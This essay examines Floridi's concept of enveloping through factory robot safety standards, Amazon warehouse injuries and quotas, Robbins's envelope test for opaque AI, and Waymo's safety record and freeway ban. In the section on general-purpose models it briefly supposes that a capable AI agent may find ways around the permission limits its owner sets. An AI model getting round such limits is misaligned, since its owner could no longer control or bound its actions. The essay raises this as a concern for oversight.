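Philip Brey, a philosopher of technology, grants that Floridi's metaphysics could be true but finds no compelling argument for it. Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, points out that we ordinarily call two things different by some criterion. Ethanol and methanol, for example, are the same in being alcohols but differ by other criteria. Floridi's basic differences are meant to exist before anyone applies a criterion, and Brey doubts that we can make sense of them. Floridi's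 general answer is that his approach is justified by how well it works in use. That would be a reason to describe things as information, but it is less clear how it could show that they are nothing more.

Corriero (2021), in *The Place of Human Beings in the Infosphere*, reports that the philosopher Maurizio Ferraris thinks the word "infosphere" confuses information in the ordinary sense with information in the computing sense. Much of what computers store is a record of something people did, and it may never inform anyone. Ferraris calls this larger mass of records the "docusphere" and compares the infosphere to the foam on top of it. He adds that the records would have no point without living people who need things.

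### Whether everything deserves respect

Floridi draws an ethical theory, information ethics, from his metaphysics. According to this theory, everything that exists has some moral worth simply as an information object, though that worth may be very small and other considerations can override it.

In Brey's reconstruction, the argument begins with people who think that only humans matter. They usually include humans who have lost their reason through injury or illness, so they must be relying on something that humans share with animals, such as the capacity to suffer. But people also respect lifeless things, such as great rocks and old monuments. The trait that all of these share is being information objects, so every information object has some worth.

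Brey agrees that animals matter and that some lifeless things deserve respect, but he rejects the conclusion. We respect a flag because of what it stands for, and other people's belongings for the sake of their owners, so a thing can deserve respect without mattering in itself. Even if rocks and monuments did matter in themselves, they might do so for different reasons. Brey adds that the theory seems to make a human being no more valuable than a vat of toxic waste.

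Floridi answered that all things can have some worth without having equal worth, just as all physical things have a size without having the same size. This is a good but partial answer. Brey had already pointed out that whatever makes a person worth more than the vat must come from outside the theory, which values things only as information objects. Learning that both robots and staff have at least minimal worth would not much help a manager choose between a floor plan that suits her robots and one that suits her staff.

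Capurro thinks value arises among the people who value things and is not a property of the things themselves. He quotes the remark that diamonds are "essentially worth nothing". Floridi asked him whether you would have no value if nobody valued you. But Capurro had already made an exception for people, who do the valuing and are themselves beyond price, so the question doesn't show that diamonds have value in themselves.

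Doyle's *A critique of information ethics* argues that Floridi has not shown why moral concern should extend beyond beings that can suffer or have preferences. Floridi replied that pain is only a symptom, and that being preoccupied with it is like thinking a dishwasher's flashing yellow light is the problem when the machine is low on salt. The comparison works against his reply, because the lack of salt matters to the owner, not to the dishwasher.

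He also proposed that we presume everything worthy of respect until we have reason to think otherwise, because nothing morally wrong will have happened if we turn out to be mistaken. That seems true only if respect for things never overrides anyone's interests, in which case it rarely changes what anyone should do. If it sometimes does override them, people can end up worse off, and a mistake would wrong them.

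### The end of traditional ethics

In *Floridi's fourth revolution and the demise of ethics*, Byron (2010) argues that the information revolution makes it possible to engineer human nature, and that traditional ethical theorising will not survive if the revolution unfolds as Floridi expects. Presumably, this is because a theory of how humans should live is hard to sustain once human nature can be redesigned.

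Floridi replied that the fourth revolution is a change in how people understand themselves, and has more to do with social networks than with futuristic robots or redesigned humans. He agreed that ethics might need an upgrade, but expected more continuity than Byron did. He also found it odd that Byron called for a radically new ethics and then rejected information ethics as "metaphysically puzzling", though Byron could consistently want a new theory and reject that particular one.

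Existing ethical theories seem able to deal with enveloping. A consequentialist can count the callers who gave up on the surgery's telephone menu, and a Kantian can ask whether the surgery treated them with respect. Horner, in *Social computing and the fourth revolution*, questions the habit of describing digital technologies as revolutions, as though an ethical concern had to be about something radically new. Similarly, Grunwald, in *The information society*, uses the term "grand narrative" for Floridi's view that digitalisation is more than another wave of mechanisation.

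### A world or only an environment

Corriero raises a worry that bears more directly on enveloping. He fears that the infosphere could become so comfortable and all-embracing that people would merely react to it, as animals do to their habitats. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll distinguished an environment, which an animal must respond to, from a world, which people can step back from and rebuild. Corriero cites the philosopher Arnold Gehlen, who thought that humans have no natural environment and so must construct one, but are also easily tamed.

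Von Uexküll himself recognised that some animals also build their surroundings, so the contrast with animals is not sharp. The worry does not depend on that contrast. When a clerk tells a customer that "the system won't let me", he is describing a rule that somebody wrote and somebody could change, though neither he nor the customer is likely to think of it that way.

Floridi's answer is what he calls infraethics, moral infrastructure that helps people act responsibly but leaves the choices to them. He thinks building a complete moral code into the environment would be paternalistic. Corriero believes infraethics would do much to keep the world open. In the clerk's case, it might mean a button that sends the request to someone with the authority to make an exception. But an organisation would have to employ that person, and infraethics gives it no particular reason to do so.

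### Enveloping without the metaphysics

The enveloping argument does not depend on the bold claim that reality consists of information. If that claim is true, it is equally true of a dishwasher and an open sink, so it cannot explain why a spray arm works in the dishwasher but would be useless in the sink. The explanation has to mention the dishwasher's racks and door, which people who believe in ordinary physical objects already believe in. Conversely, someone could accept the metaphysics and still think that AI succeeds mainly because of better learning methods.

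In Syndicate's symposium, Floridi calls enveloping a metaphysical concept. He contrasts it with Heidegger's enframing, a way of seeing the world as raw material to be exploited. He argues that enveloping changes the world itself, not merely how people conceive of it. But a farmer who puts up a fence also changes the world itself without needing a theory of ultimate reality.

The modest sense of "infosphere" is still useful because it presents the lawnmower's wire, the barcode and the telephone menu as changes to one shared environment rather than unrelated conveniences. We can then ask whether these changes have a cumulative effect, although a common name does not show that they do. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Fourth Information Revolution and its Ethical and Policy Implications* (2015), Floridi said in a talk that AI inscribes the world rather than describing it, because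 society builds an environment in which AI can operate. The picture of the diver adds the question of who is at home in that environment and who needs special equipment, which people might never ask if they looked at one machine at a time.

Like the parable of the marriage, this language makes it easy to forget who decides. Floridi writes that the digital is "spilling over into the analogue", a phrase that leaves out the people who ordered the equipment. Blasimme, in the Syndicate symposium, gets the impression from Floridi's 2023 book that the process has its own momentum, and that people can question it but not stop it. Floridi replied that he hopes to work on how human freedom can shape the future through better design, which leaves open who would do the designing.

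He has considered the people who lose out. In the 2007 lecture, he predicted that the digital divide would become a chasm within societies as well as between them. He also described workers in China who played online games for up to twelve hours a day, in overcrowded rooms, to produce virtual goods for sale to other players. But the picture of fish and divers does not distinguish these workers from whoever profits from their work, since all of them are human and therefore divers.

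## Factory robot cells and Amazon's warehouses

A fenced robot cell in a factory works much like Floridi's dishwasher. In a cell where a robot arm welds brackets to car doors, for example, a clamp holds each door in the same position, a feeder supplies each bracket the same way up, and fixed lamps give the robot's camera the same light day and night. The arm can then repeat the same movements all day. A fence surrounds the arm, and its gate has an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when somebody opens the gate. The trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2018) called fences with interlocked gates the most common protection against robots.

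The clamp, feeder and lamps help the robot do its job, and the fence protects people, but in practice the two purposes overlap. The safety regulator OSHA says in its technical manual that a robot's movements are predictable if the parts and surroundings stay constant, and that a change to either can affect them. Keeping them constant helps the robot weld in the right place and lets workers know where the arm will go next. The fence also helps the welding by keeping out people who might disturb the clamp.

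People still have to enter robot cells for repairs. OSHA cites a 1984 report on a worker who entered a robot's working range to do maintenance. The robot pinned the worker against a steel safety pole.

### The spaces around a robot

The main international standard for the safety of industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the tool, the parts and the safeguards. ISO (2025), the International Organization for Standardization, published a revision in February 2025, the first since 2011. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, count 81 defined terms in the new Part 1, up from 38, and many of the additions concern spaces and distances. Four spaces matter most:

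- The *maximum space* is everything that the robot, its tool and the part it carries could sweep through.
- The *restricted space* is what remains of this once mechanical stops or software limits hold the robot back.
- The *operating space* is what the robot actually uses in its current program.
- The *safeguarded space* is the area that the fence or some other protection encloses.

An arm that can reach two metres in every direction has a large maximum space. If a stop lets it turn only towards the welding table, the fence can stand much closer on the other sides, which leaves more floor space for people.

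The maximum space is close to what Floridi meant by "envelope" in 2011. None of the four spaces is an envelope in his later sense, which depends on whether the machine succeeds. ISO 10218 is about harm, so a cell could fully comply with it while the robot ran with no parts to weld because the feeder was empty.

ISO also limits the standard to workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults, and leaves out robots for homes, hospitals and public services. A factory owner can control who is near the robots as well as how the floor is laid out, which nobody can do on a public street.

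### Outside the fence

Nelson Shea (2025), who chaired the ISO working group on industrial robot safety, explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* that a cell is any robot installation with safeguards that protect people. These can be scanners, light curtains or safety functions in the robot, so a cell does not need a fence. She says the 2011 edition of Part 1 of the ISO standard required only a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20.

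The fence guarantees that nobody is within the robot's reach, so engineers who remove it need another way to keep people safe. ISO lists three capabilities for robots that share a space with people. With hand-guided control, a person leads the arm. With power and force limiting, the robot may touch people but not hard enough to injure them. With speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how far away people are, and the robot slows or stops before they get too close.

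In simplified form, the distance it must keep is

*D* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *b* + *m*,

where *v*ₕ and *v*ᵣ are the speeds at which the person and the robot approach each other, *t*ᵣ is the time the system takes to react, *t*ₛ is the time the robot then takes to stop, *b* is its braking distance and *m* is a margin for errors of measurement. Take a person walking at 1.6 metres a second and a robot moving at 1 metre a second, which reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.4. With a margin of 20 centimetres, the robot must begin to stop when the person is 1.3 metres away. At a quarter of that speed, if it can stop in 0.1 seconds, 56 centimetres will do.

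A robot without a fence tends to work more slowly when people are near. Better sensors replace some of the fencing, as in Floridi's trade-off, but the setting still matters. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application can be collaborative. For example, a gentle arm that is safe to stand beside when it holds a box of tissues is much less safe when it holds a hot metal bolt.

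Most new robots still go into conventional installations. *Unfulfilled* (Kowalski, 2025) cites industry figures that put collaborative robots at about 10% of installations worldwide in 2022, triple their share five years earlier.

### Shelves that come to the worker

Kowalski uses "collaborative robot" more loosely than engineers do, to include the machines that carry shelves to workers in large warehouses. Amazon acquired its version when it bought Kiva Systems in 2012. The robots are low, flat vehicles that work in an area closed to people during normal operation. This area resembles a very large robot cell, with the workers standing around the edge.

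Printed codes mark the warehouse floor in a grid. A robot finds its position by reading the code beneath it, so it does not have to recognise its surroundings. People stay off the grid, so the robot also does not have to predict how they will move.

Workers at the edge load goods into tall shelving units, and software records which compartment holds what. The goods need not be in any order a person would understand, so a phone charger may sit beside a jar of honey. When a customer orders the charger, the software picks a unit and a robot. The robot drives under the unit, lifts it and carries it to a work station, where a worker takes out the charger and boxes it. Then the robot leaves and another brings the next unit.

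Amazon's warehouses fit Floridi's account of difficulty and complexity well. Walking to the right aisle and picking out a charger takes skill that robots lacked. Directing thousands of shelves around a grid takes a lot of computation but little skill. Amazon rearranged the building, which Autor called environmental control, so that machines could do the computation, and it left the grasping to people.

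In the kitchen that Agre and Horswill described, anyone could see which eggs were in use from where they lay. In the warehouse, the locations of items are recorded only in a database, so a worker without the software could find the charger only by searching.

Amazon has adapted other floors in a similar way. Fortune (2019) described a site in Goodyear, Arizona, where robots carried packages across the floor and dropped them into chutes by postcode. Amazon had more than 750,000 mobile robots when it reported on its 2022 safety record, and in July 2025 it announced its millionth robot. Its newer machines have also begun to grasp items. Vulcan, an arm with force sensors introduced in May 2025, can pick and stow about three quarters of the items in stock, according to the company. It uses the same shelving that people use, so here Amazon improved the machine and left most of its surroundings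 unchanged.

### What the robots replaced

Kowalski studied a US online retailer, which he calls Sigma, that used all the main methods at once. In its oldest type of warehouse, workers pull carts by hand that weigh hundreds of pounds when full. But they choose their own route and speed, have to know where things are, and find ways to chat even though managers discourage it. In other warehouses, a conveyor belt brings boxes to workers who stand between the belt and the shelves.

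Robots spare workers the hauling and much or all of the walking. Where robots bring the shelves, a worker has only a few feet to move in. She can start and stop the machine, but she must wait for it before starting the next task, and it shows her productivity in real time. A Sigma employee who wrote training materials said that new pickers could work with the robots after an hour's instruction, whereas the older methods took several weeks to learn. The shorter training is convenient for new workers but also makes them easier to replace.

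Amazon's chief robotics technologist, Tye Brady, told Fortune that robots "extend human capability" by moving people to problem-solving and thinking on their feet. This may be true of the technicians, but taking the next item off a shelf that software has chosen seems to involve little problem-solving.

### Injuries at Amazon

Published comparisons of Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses seem to contradict one another. Reveal, the newsroom of the Center for Investigative Reporting, obtained internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses. According to Engadget, serious injuries were 50% more frequent at the sites with robots between 2016 and 2019. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of trade unions, calculated that robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, a rate more than 54% higher than at the other sites, according to OnLabor. At one warehouse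 in Tracy, California, the serious injury rate nearly quadrupled in the four years after the robots arrived.

Amazon disputed Reveal's definition of a serious injury and said the numbers were high because it gives injured workers time to recuperate, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses* (2020). Amazon reported that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable injuries and injuries that made workers miss work.

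Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found 40% fewer severe injuries at robotic warehouses but 77% more non-severe ones. Their data covered more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Severe injuries were those that made people miss work, such as broken bones and bad falls. Non-severe ones were mostly sprains, strains and repetitive-motion injuries, which often led to lighter duties but not absence. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) adds that the rise in non-severe injuries was especially sharp around Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays.

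Different definitions of a serious injury explain much of the apparent contradiction. Reveal and the unions counted an injury as serious if it led to either absence or lighter duties, so they included many injuries that Ravindran and colleagues classed as non-severe. Robots can therefore reduce the injuries that cause absence while increasing the total. Suppose that one in five of the injuries at conventional sites caused absence. If those fell by 40% and the rest rose by 77%, the total would rise by about 54%, which happens to be the unions' figure. If half of them had caused absence, the total would rise by only about 19%.

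Amazon's figures for 2022 are harder to reconcile with the others because they count recordable injuries, which include many less severe ones. The gap may also have closed after 2020. But simply comparing injury rates, as Amazon, Reveal and the unions all do, cannot show whether the robots were responsible, because robotic and conventional sites may also differ in their goods, age and staff.

Ravindran and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to a faster pace of work. They also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Some who worked with robots called the job "not physically exhausting" and preferred it to a conventional warehouse, but they also described targets that were in some cases two to three times as high, and work so repetitive that they burned out or "zoned out".

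In December 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, published a report that also blamed the speed of work for injuries at Amazon. They described an internal company study, Project Soteria, that had linked faster work to injuries, and accused Amazon of rejecting the study's recommendations. Amazon replied that the report was wrong and used outdated information, and that another internal team had found Soteria's conclusions invalid.

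### Robots without higher quotas

At Sigma, by contrast, neither the productivity standards nor the productivity workers achieved differed significantly between carts, conveyors and robots. Any harm that robots did there is therefore unlikely to have come from higher quotas.

Kowalski surveyed 1,506 hourly workers at 16 of Sigma's warehouses in 2022 and 2023. Between 52% and 58% of eligible workers replied, depending on the type of warehouse. He put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and adjusted for age, pay, department and length of service, among other factors.

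| Measure | Robots compared with carts |
|---|---|
| Say over one's own work | 0.066 lower |
| Variety and learning | 0.059 lower |
| Support from co-workers | 0.048 lower |
| Job security | 0.069 lower |
| Job satisfaction | 0.062 lower |
| Alienation | 0.060 higher |
| Intention to leave | 0.080 higher |
| Physical demands | No significant difference |

These differences are modest. The loss of say over one's work is about a quarter of a point on the original five-point scale. The results were about as bad with conveyors as with robots, so Kowalski concludes that the robots continue an old form of managerial control.

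Some of the results depend on the adjustments. Before adjustment, workers at robotic sites were slightly more satisfied than those with carts (6.94 out of 10 against 6.84) and about equally alienated. With only 16 warehouses, this dependence is a reason for caution. The finding that workers at robotic sites have less say over their work is more convincing, because it also appears in the raw averages. It also fits how these sites operate, because the machines choose the workers' routes.

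Kowalski also compared two kinds of robot. One follows a worker around the building or passes goods between workers, and the other brings shelves to a worker who stays put. Workers who stayed put reported greater physical demands, by 0.078, less support from colleagues and less job security. Both kinds of robot save workers from hauling, so these differences suggest that confinement itself does some harm. But he measured physical demands with a single question about whether people had enough energy left after work, and he did not measure injuries.

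### The space and the quota

At Amazon, quotas rose when the robots were introduced, and strains became more common. At Sigma, quotas stayed the same and workers reported no clear increase in physical demands, but they had less control over their work and were more isolated. The faster pace most likely causes most of the additional strain injuries, while the loss of control and the isolation most likely come mainly from the adapted space. This division is rough because it is inferred from two companies and two different kinds of data. Standing in one spot and repeating a few movements would presumably cause some strains at any speed.

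An employer could change the pace of work without altering the warehouse, by lowering the targets, lengthening the breaks or rotating people between tasks. George Mason University recommends realistic goals and rotation. The employer would not always have to renegotiate contracts either. Miszczynski's *Draining Bodies without Care* draws on 114 interviews with workers at two Amazon warehouses in Poland. Their contracts stated no number of items per hour, though software directed and tracked their work through ten-hour shifts. The company applied the same standards to everyone, whatever their age or size, except that men and women had different lifting limits.

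But the adapted space makes the higher quota possible. If a picker spends forty minutes of every hour walking and twenty taking items off shelves, bringing the shelves to her lets her pick three times as many items without moving her hands any faster. Her shoulders also make three times as many movements, and she loses the walks that rested them. Her employer could choose to let her pick at the old rate, but the building makes the higher quota much more profitable, because at the old rate the employer would give up much of the extra output it bought the robots for.

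Leif Jentoft, a co-founder of RightHand Robotics, which makes a robotic picking arm, told Supply Chain Dive that the pressure on workers comes from customers' demand for fast delivery, and that robots can meet that demand without rushing workers. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he is right that robots do not set quotas, and a fully automatic warehouse would have no pickers to rush.

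Amazon seems to have planned for other outcomes too. Delfanti and Frey, in *Humanly Extended Automation or the Future of Work Seen through Amazon Patents*, analysed the company's patents and concluded that workers were not about to disappear from its warehouses. Many of the patents describe machines that would watch workers more closely or speed them up. Others describe people sensing and acting on a machine's behalf, as its "living and sensing appendages". Companies patent many things they never build, so the patents are better evidence of what Amazon considered than of what it will do. Vulcan, by contrast, suggests a move towards machines that do the sensing themselves.

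These warehouses strongly support Floridi's claim that machines succeed because people adapt their surroundings, and fairly strongly support his claim that people then have to adjust. They fit his hopes for better design less well. Amazon controls the floor, the software and the targets, so it could change them, but it gains from the speed while the workers get most of the strains. Injuries cost a company something, but Miszczynski argues that Amazon organises for constant turnover and treats worn-out workers as replaceable.

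One company chose the layout and the quotas together, and people know whom to blame, so none of this is drift within a single warehouse. Drift could still occur across the industry. If customers come to expect next-morning delivery, a retailer that slows its pickers may lose orders to one that does not, and the pace of the whole trade may rise without anybody choosing it. In that case a legal limit on quotas would do more to restrain the pace than one considerate employer could.

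## Streets for driverless cars

A city cannot close its streets to people the way Amazon can close a warehouse floor. In 2019 Floridi predicted that driverless cars would become a commodity once people could envelop the cars' surroundings. He thought an airport shuttle could plausibly drive itself, because an airport is highly controlled, but that the school bus serving his village could not. The bus driver has to manage on country roads in snow, sometimes without satellite coverage, and nobody was likely to adapt those conditions for a machine.

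Floridi had already said in 2011 that if driverless vehicles were getting around with less trouble, it was because their surroundings had come to suit them (quoted in Robbins, 2019, *AI and the path to envelopment*).

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, now gives more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*), and almost nobody has rebuilt a street for it. This counts against Floridi's prediction, but less than it might seem, because people had already adapted the same streets to an earlier machine, the car.

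### When an opaque machine is acceptable

Floridi uses envelopes to explain when machines succeed, whereas Robbins, a philosopher of technology, uses them to decide when machines are acceptable. He starts from the problem that nobody can say exactly why a machine-learning system gave a particular answer. In some cases he finds this intolerable. Someone who is refused a loan deserves a reason, for example. But some systems work well precisely because they don't rely on reasons that people can put into words, so a general demand for explanations would throw away much of their value. Robbins would instead allow opaque systems inside envelopes that prevent harm. To build an envelope, he says, we need to know five things about the machine:

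- its *training data*, the examples it learned from;
- its *inputs*, meaning the combined data from all its sensors and other sources;
- its *function*, or what it is for;
- its *outputs*, which include everything it is capable of doing;
- its *boundaries*, the physical or virtual limits on the situations it will meet.

Robbins's model case is a program that classifies moles. Its training data are pictures of moles, its input is a new picture, its function is to detect cancer, and its output is "malignant" or "not malignant". Nobody knows how it decides, but Robbins thinks nobody needs to if it does better than dermatologists. The training data still matter, because developers trained such programs mostly on pictures of fair-skinned patients, and the programs do worse on darker skin. A doctor who knows this can test the program first or restrict its use.

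The five items don't all have to be narrow. Robbins imagines an app that can draw on weather reports, the user's voice, pictures of her face and practically any other data, but is harmless because it can only advise her whether to wear a jacket. Robbins would even accept a machine about which we know only that it has rotating blades and swinging hammers, as long as it stayed inside the protected arena of the television programme *Robot Wars*. The arena keeps people away from the machine, as a fence does with a factory robot.

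He is less convincing about a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. If it misses one, he says, the caller is no worse off than without the program. But an operator who trusts the program may take its silence as reassurance and ask fewer questions, which could leave the caller worse off. Knowing a machine's outputs is therefore not always enough to predict the harm, which can depend on how people respond to them.

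### Robbins's dilemma for driverless cars

A driverless car can meet almost any combination of weather, traffic and pedestrians, and its mistakes can kill. Robbins thinks a proper envelope for it would exclude everything unexpected. Pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers would have to stay off the road, signs and lane markings would send out signals, and the car could not leave the enveloped area.

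He doesn't recommend building this. He warns that envelopes can themselves be unethical, such as when people who cannot afford a driverless car have to drive on crumbling roads while the money goes to new roads for driverless cars. He argues that we should find out what envelope a machine needs before introducing it, so that we have a chance to decide the machine isn't worth it.

Anyone who wants to use a machine without an envelope therefore faces one of two problems. We may know too little about the machine to build an envelope, as Robbins thinks is the case with digital assistants, and so be unable to prevent harm. Or we may know that the machine will do harm where we put it, but find an envelope too expensive or impractical, as with driverless cars. Robbins holds that regulators, users and bystanders should accept neither situation, and that it would be unethical to use a machine whose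 envelope is too difficult to create.

The dilemma is flawed because it counts the harm a machine does but not the harm it prevents. Human drivers also meet an unlimited range of situations and can kill people, and a driver who has just hit a lamp post often cannot say why. Elon Musk had made a crude version of this objection, claiming that critics of self-driving cars were killing people. Robbins answers the objection by saying that no utilitarian calculation can change how disturbing it is that your car may hit a pedestrian or a barrier for unknown reasons. But being hit by a drowsy human is disturbing too, and if that happens much more often, it is hard to see why the thought of an unexplained crash by a machine should decide the matter.

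He has a better argument about a hypothetical robot that decides which hospital patients to treat first. He grants that it might do less harm than human staff, but argues that confirming this would be next to impossible, especially before anyone used it. If the same were true of cars, we would have to rely on knowing their envelopes. But we can also judge an opaque machine by its results, which are now available for cars. Loke (2019), in *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things*, lists enveloping and the validation of black boxes as separate approaches, and suggests combining several.

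### General-purpose models

Robbins accepts that his proposal would rule out general AI, since "general is the opposite of precise". This did not trouble him in 2019 because he thought general AI was not even on the horizon. He compared discussing its ethics to discussing the ethics of eating unicorn meat.

Today's models may or may not be what he meant by general AI, but they have the features he said would make a machine impossible to envelop. Their developers disclose little about the training data. The models accept any text or image as input, their function is whatever the user asks for, and an AI agent's outputs include actions as well as words. Applying the proposal to the models themselves would forbid some of the most widely used software in the world.

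It works better when applied to particular uses of a model. Robbins asks what counts as "the machine" in a car that contains many algorithms, and answers that we should evaluate both the whole car and each part. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort letters among twelve departments, and the surrounding software accepts only the name of a department from the model. The model can write many other kinds of text, but the worst this system can do is send a letter to the wrong department. The hospital may know little about the training data, but it can check whether letters in poor English are misdirected more often.

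This doesn't help much with an agent that can send email, spend money and run code. Its owner can restrict its permissions, but each restriction also removes something she wanted it to do. Unlike a mole classifier, a capable agent may also find a way around its limits, so its owner has to know how secure those limits are as well as where they lie. Robbins's five questions are still worth asking about such an agent, but the accurate answer to several of them would be "almost anything".

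### Choosing streets instead of changing them

Engineers design a driverless car to operate under particular conditions, which they call its operational design domain. The domain specifies kinds of road, a geographical area, speeds, weather and sometimes times of day. SAE International, an engineering body, uses the idea to distinguish its levels of automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that a Level 4 car does all the driving without supervision under certain conditions, while a Level 5 car would do so under all conditions and does not yet exist. Waymo's cars are Level 4.

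A domain of this kind resembles an envelope, but a company can define one without altering the streets. It picks streets its cars can handle, maps them in detail, and programs the cars to stay within the border. If the domain excludes heavy snow, the cars stop operating when it snows heavily. Waymo extends its domain in steps. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, these include trials on closed courses and phased testing on public roads.

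The map is the main thing made specifically for the car. With it, the car doesn't have to work out a junction's layout from scratch, much as a scanner that reads a barcode doesn't have to recognise the tin. Waymo does envelop streets in that sense, but it does so by recording them in a database, which leaves pedestrians no worse off.

Remote staff can also step in when a car meets a problem. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that because of this help the cars are not autonomous, only highly automated. Some of their apparent ability comes from people, as it did with book-scanning software that relied on people to decipher smudged words.

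Still, most of the improvement came from the cars, which can now drive unaided along streets that have barely changed since earlier models failed there. Enveloping does explain why those streets were fairly orderly to begin with. Road authorities provided lane markings, traffic lights, standard signs and separate pavements for people driving fast vehicles, and these all help a computer to predict what will happen next.

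The domain is only where engineers intend the car to work, so if the car fails there, its envelope is smaller than they believed.

### Waymo's record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which someone reported an injury, whoever was at fault.

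| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo had about 180 such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. It also had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. Waymo's crash rate varies much less from place to place than the human rate, so its advantage looks largest where people crash most.

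Waymo raises the figure for human drivers, assuming that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the overall reduction would still be about 74%. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, and none of the areas gets much snow. The human drivers include drunk and exhausted ones, which is reasonable for estimating how the cars would change road safety today, but an alert and sober driver would be harder to beat. Reimer also points out that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so results from earlier miles are an imperfect guide to the current version.

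Independent research has found broadly similar results. IIHS examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, during which Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. It had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

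IIHS could do this only for Waymo, because companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily. The evidence that Waymo's cars are safe therefore doesn't apply to its competitors' cars.

These results are a serious problem for Robbins's view. He argued that it would be unethical to use a driverless car that nobody could envelop. If American cities had followed his advice, there would probably have been several hundred more injury crashes. He could reply that the good record depends on a restricted domain, which is an envelope of sorts. That is partly right, but the domain includes pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, and he said a proper envelope would have to keep them all out.

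### Closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. A freeway looks easier to drive on than a city street, since it has no crossings or pedestrians and traffic on each side goes the same way, but Waymo's cars had trouble when road crews changed the freeway.

In spring 2026, Waymo robotaxis drove past signs closing a ramp and into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May. In June it reported more than a dozen such incidents in a federal recall filing (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It gradually resumed the rides from late July.

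On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. A department spokesman told the Associated Press that the cars were an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into zones where people were working (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

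Days later, Waymo issued two recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One concerned closed freeway lanes and the other manual traffic control (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). In the second case, cars had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole fleet.

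Waymo's cars have also driven past school buses in Atlanta and Austin that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out, a signal that generally requires American drivers to stop. The company updated its software in November 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the federal safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry a year later into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it.

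The good crash figures are consistent with the freeway ban. Waymo's human benchmark covers surface streets but not freeways, so the 82% figure cannot be used to judge whether the cars are safer than human drivers on freeways. Crash counts also leave out a car that drives through a work zone and happens to hit nobody.

Most of these failures happened where a person had temporarily overruled the permanent road layout with a closure sign, a raised hand or a stop arm. Agre and Horswill's simulated cook got into similar trouble when somebody left tomorrow's eggs on the counter. Human drivers recognise that a police officer in the road overrides a green light, even if they have never seen that junction closed. Floridi's prediction looks most nearly right in these cases, because the cars do seem to need either better judgement or more help from their surroundings.

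### Permission for a stated domain

The department imposed the Californian ban by changing Waymo's permit to exclude freeways. The rest of the permit stayed in force, so the cars kept operating on ordinary streets. The department will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

Other governments also tie approval to a domain. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. The first version allowed them only at speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Later amendments raised the limit to 130. These conditions come close to part of the envelope Robbins described, except that human drivers may use the road too. Governments have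 since negotiated a broader UN regulation for automated driving systems that requires manufacturers to define a system's operational design domain and show that the system is safe within it. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving also requires a company to get approval for the particular area where its vehicles will run.

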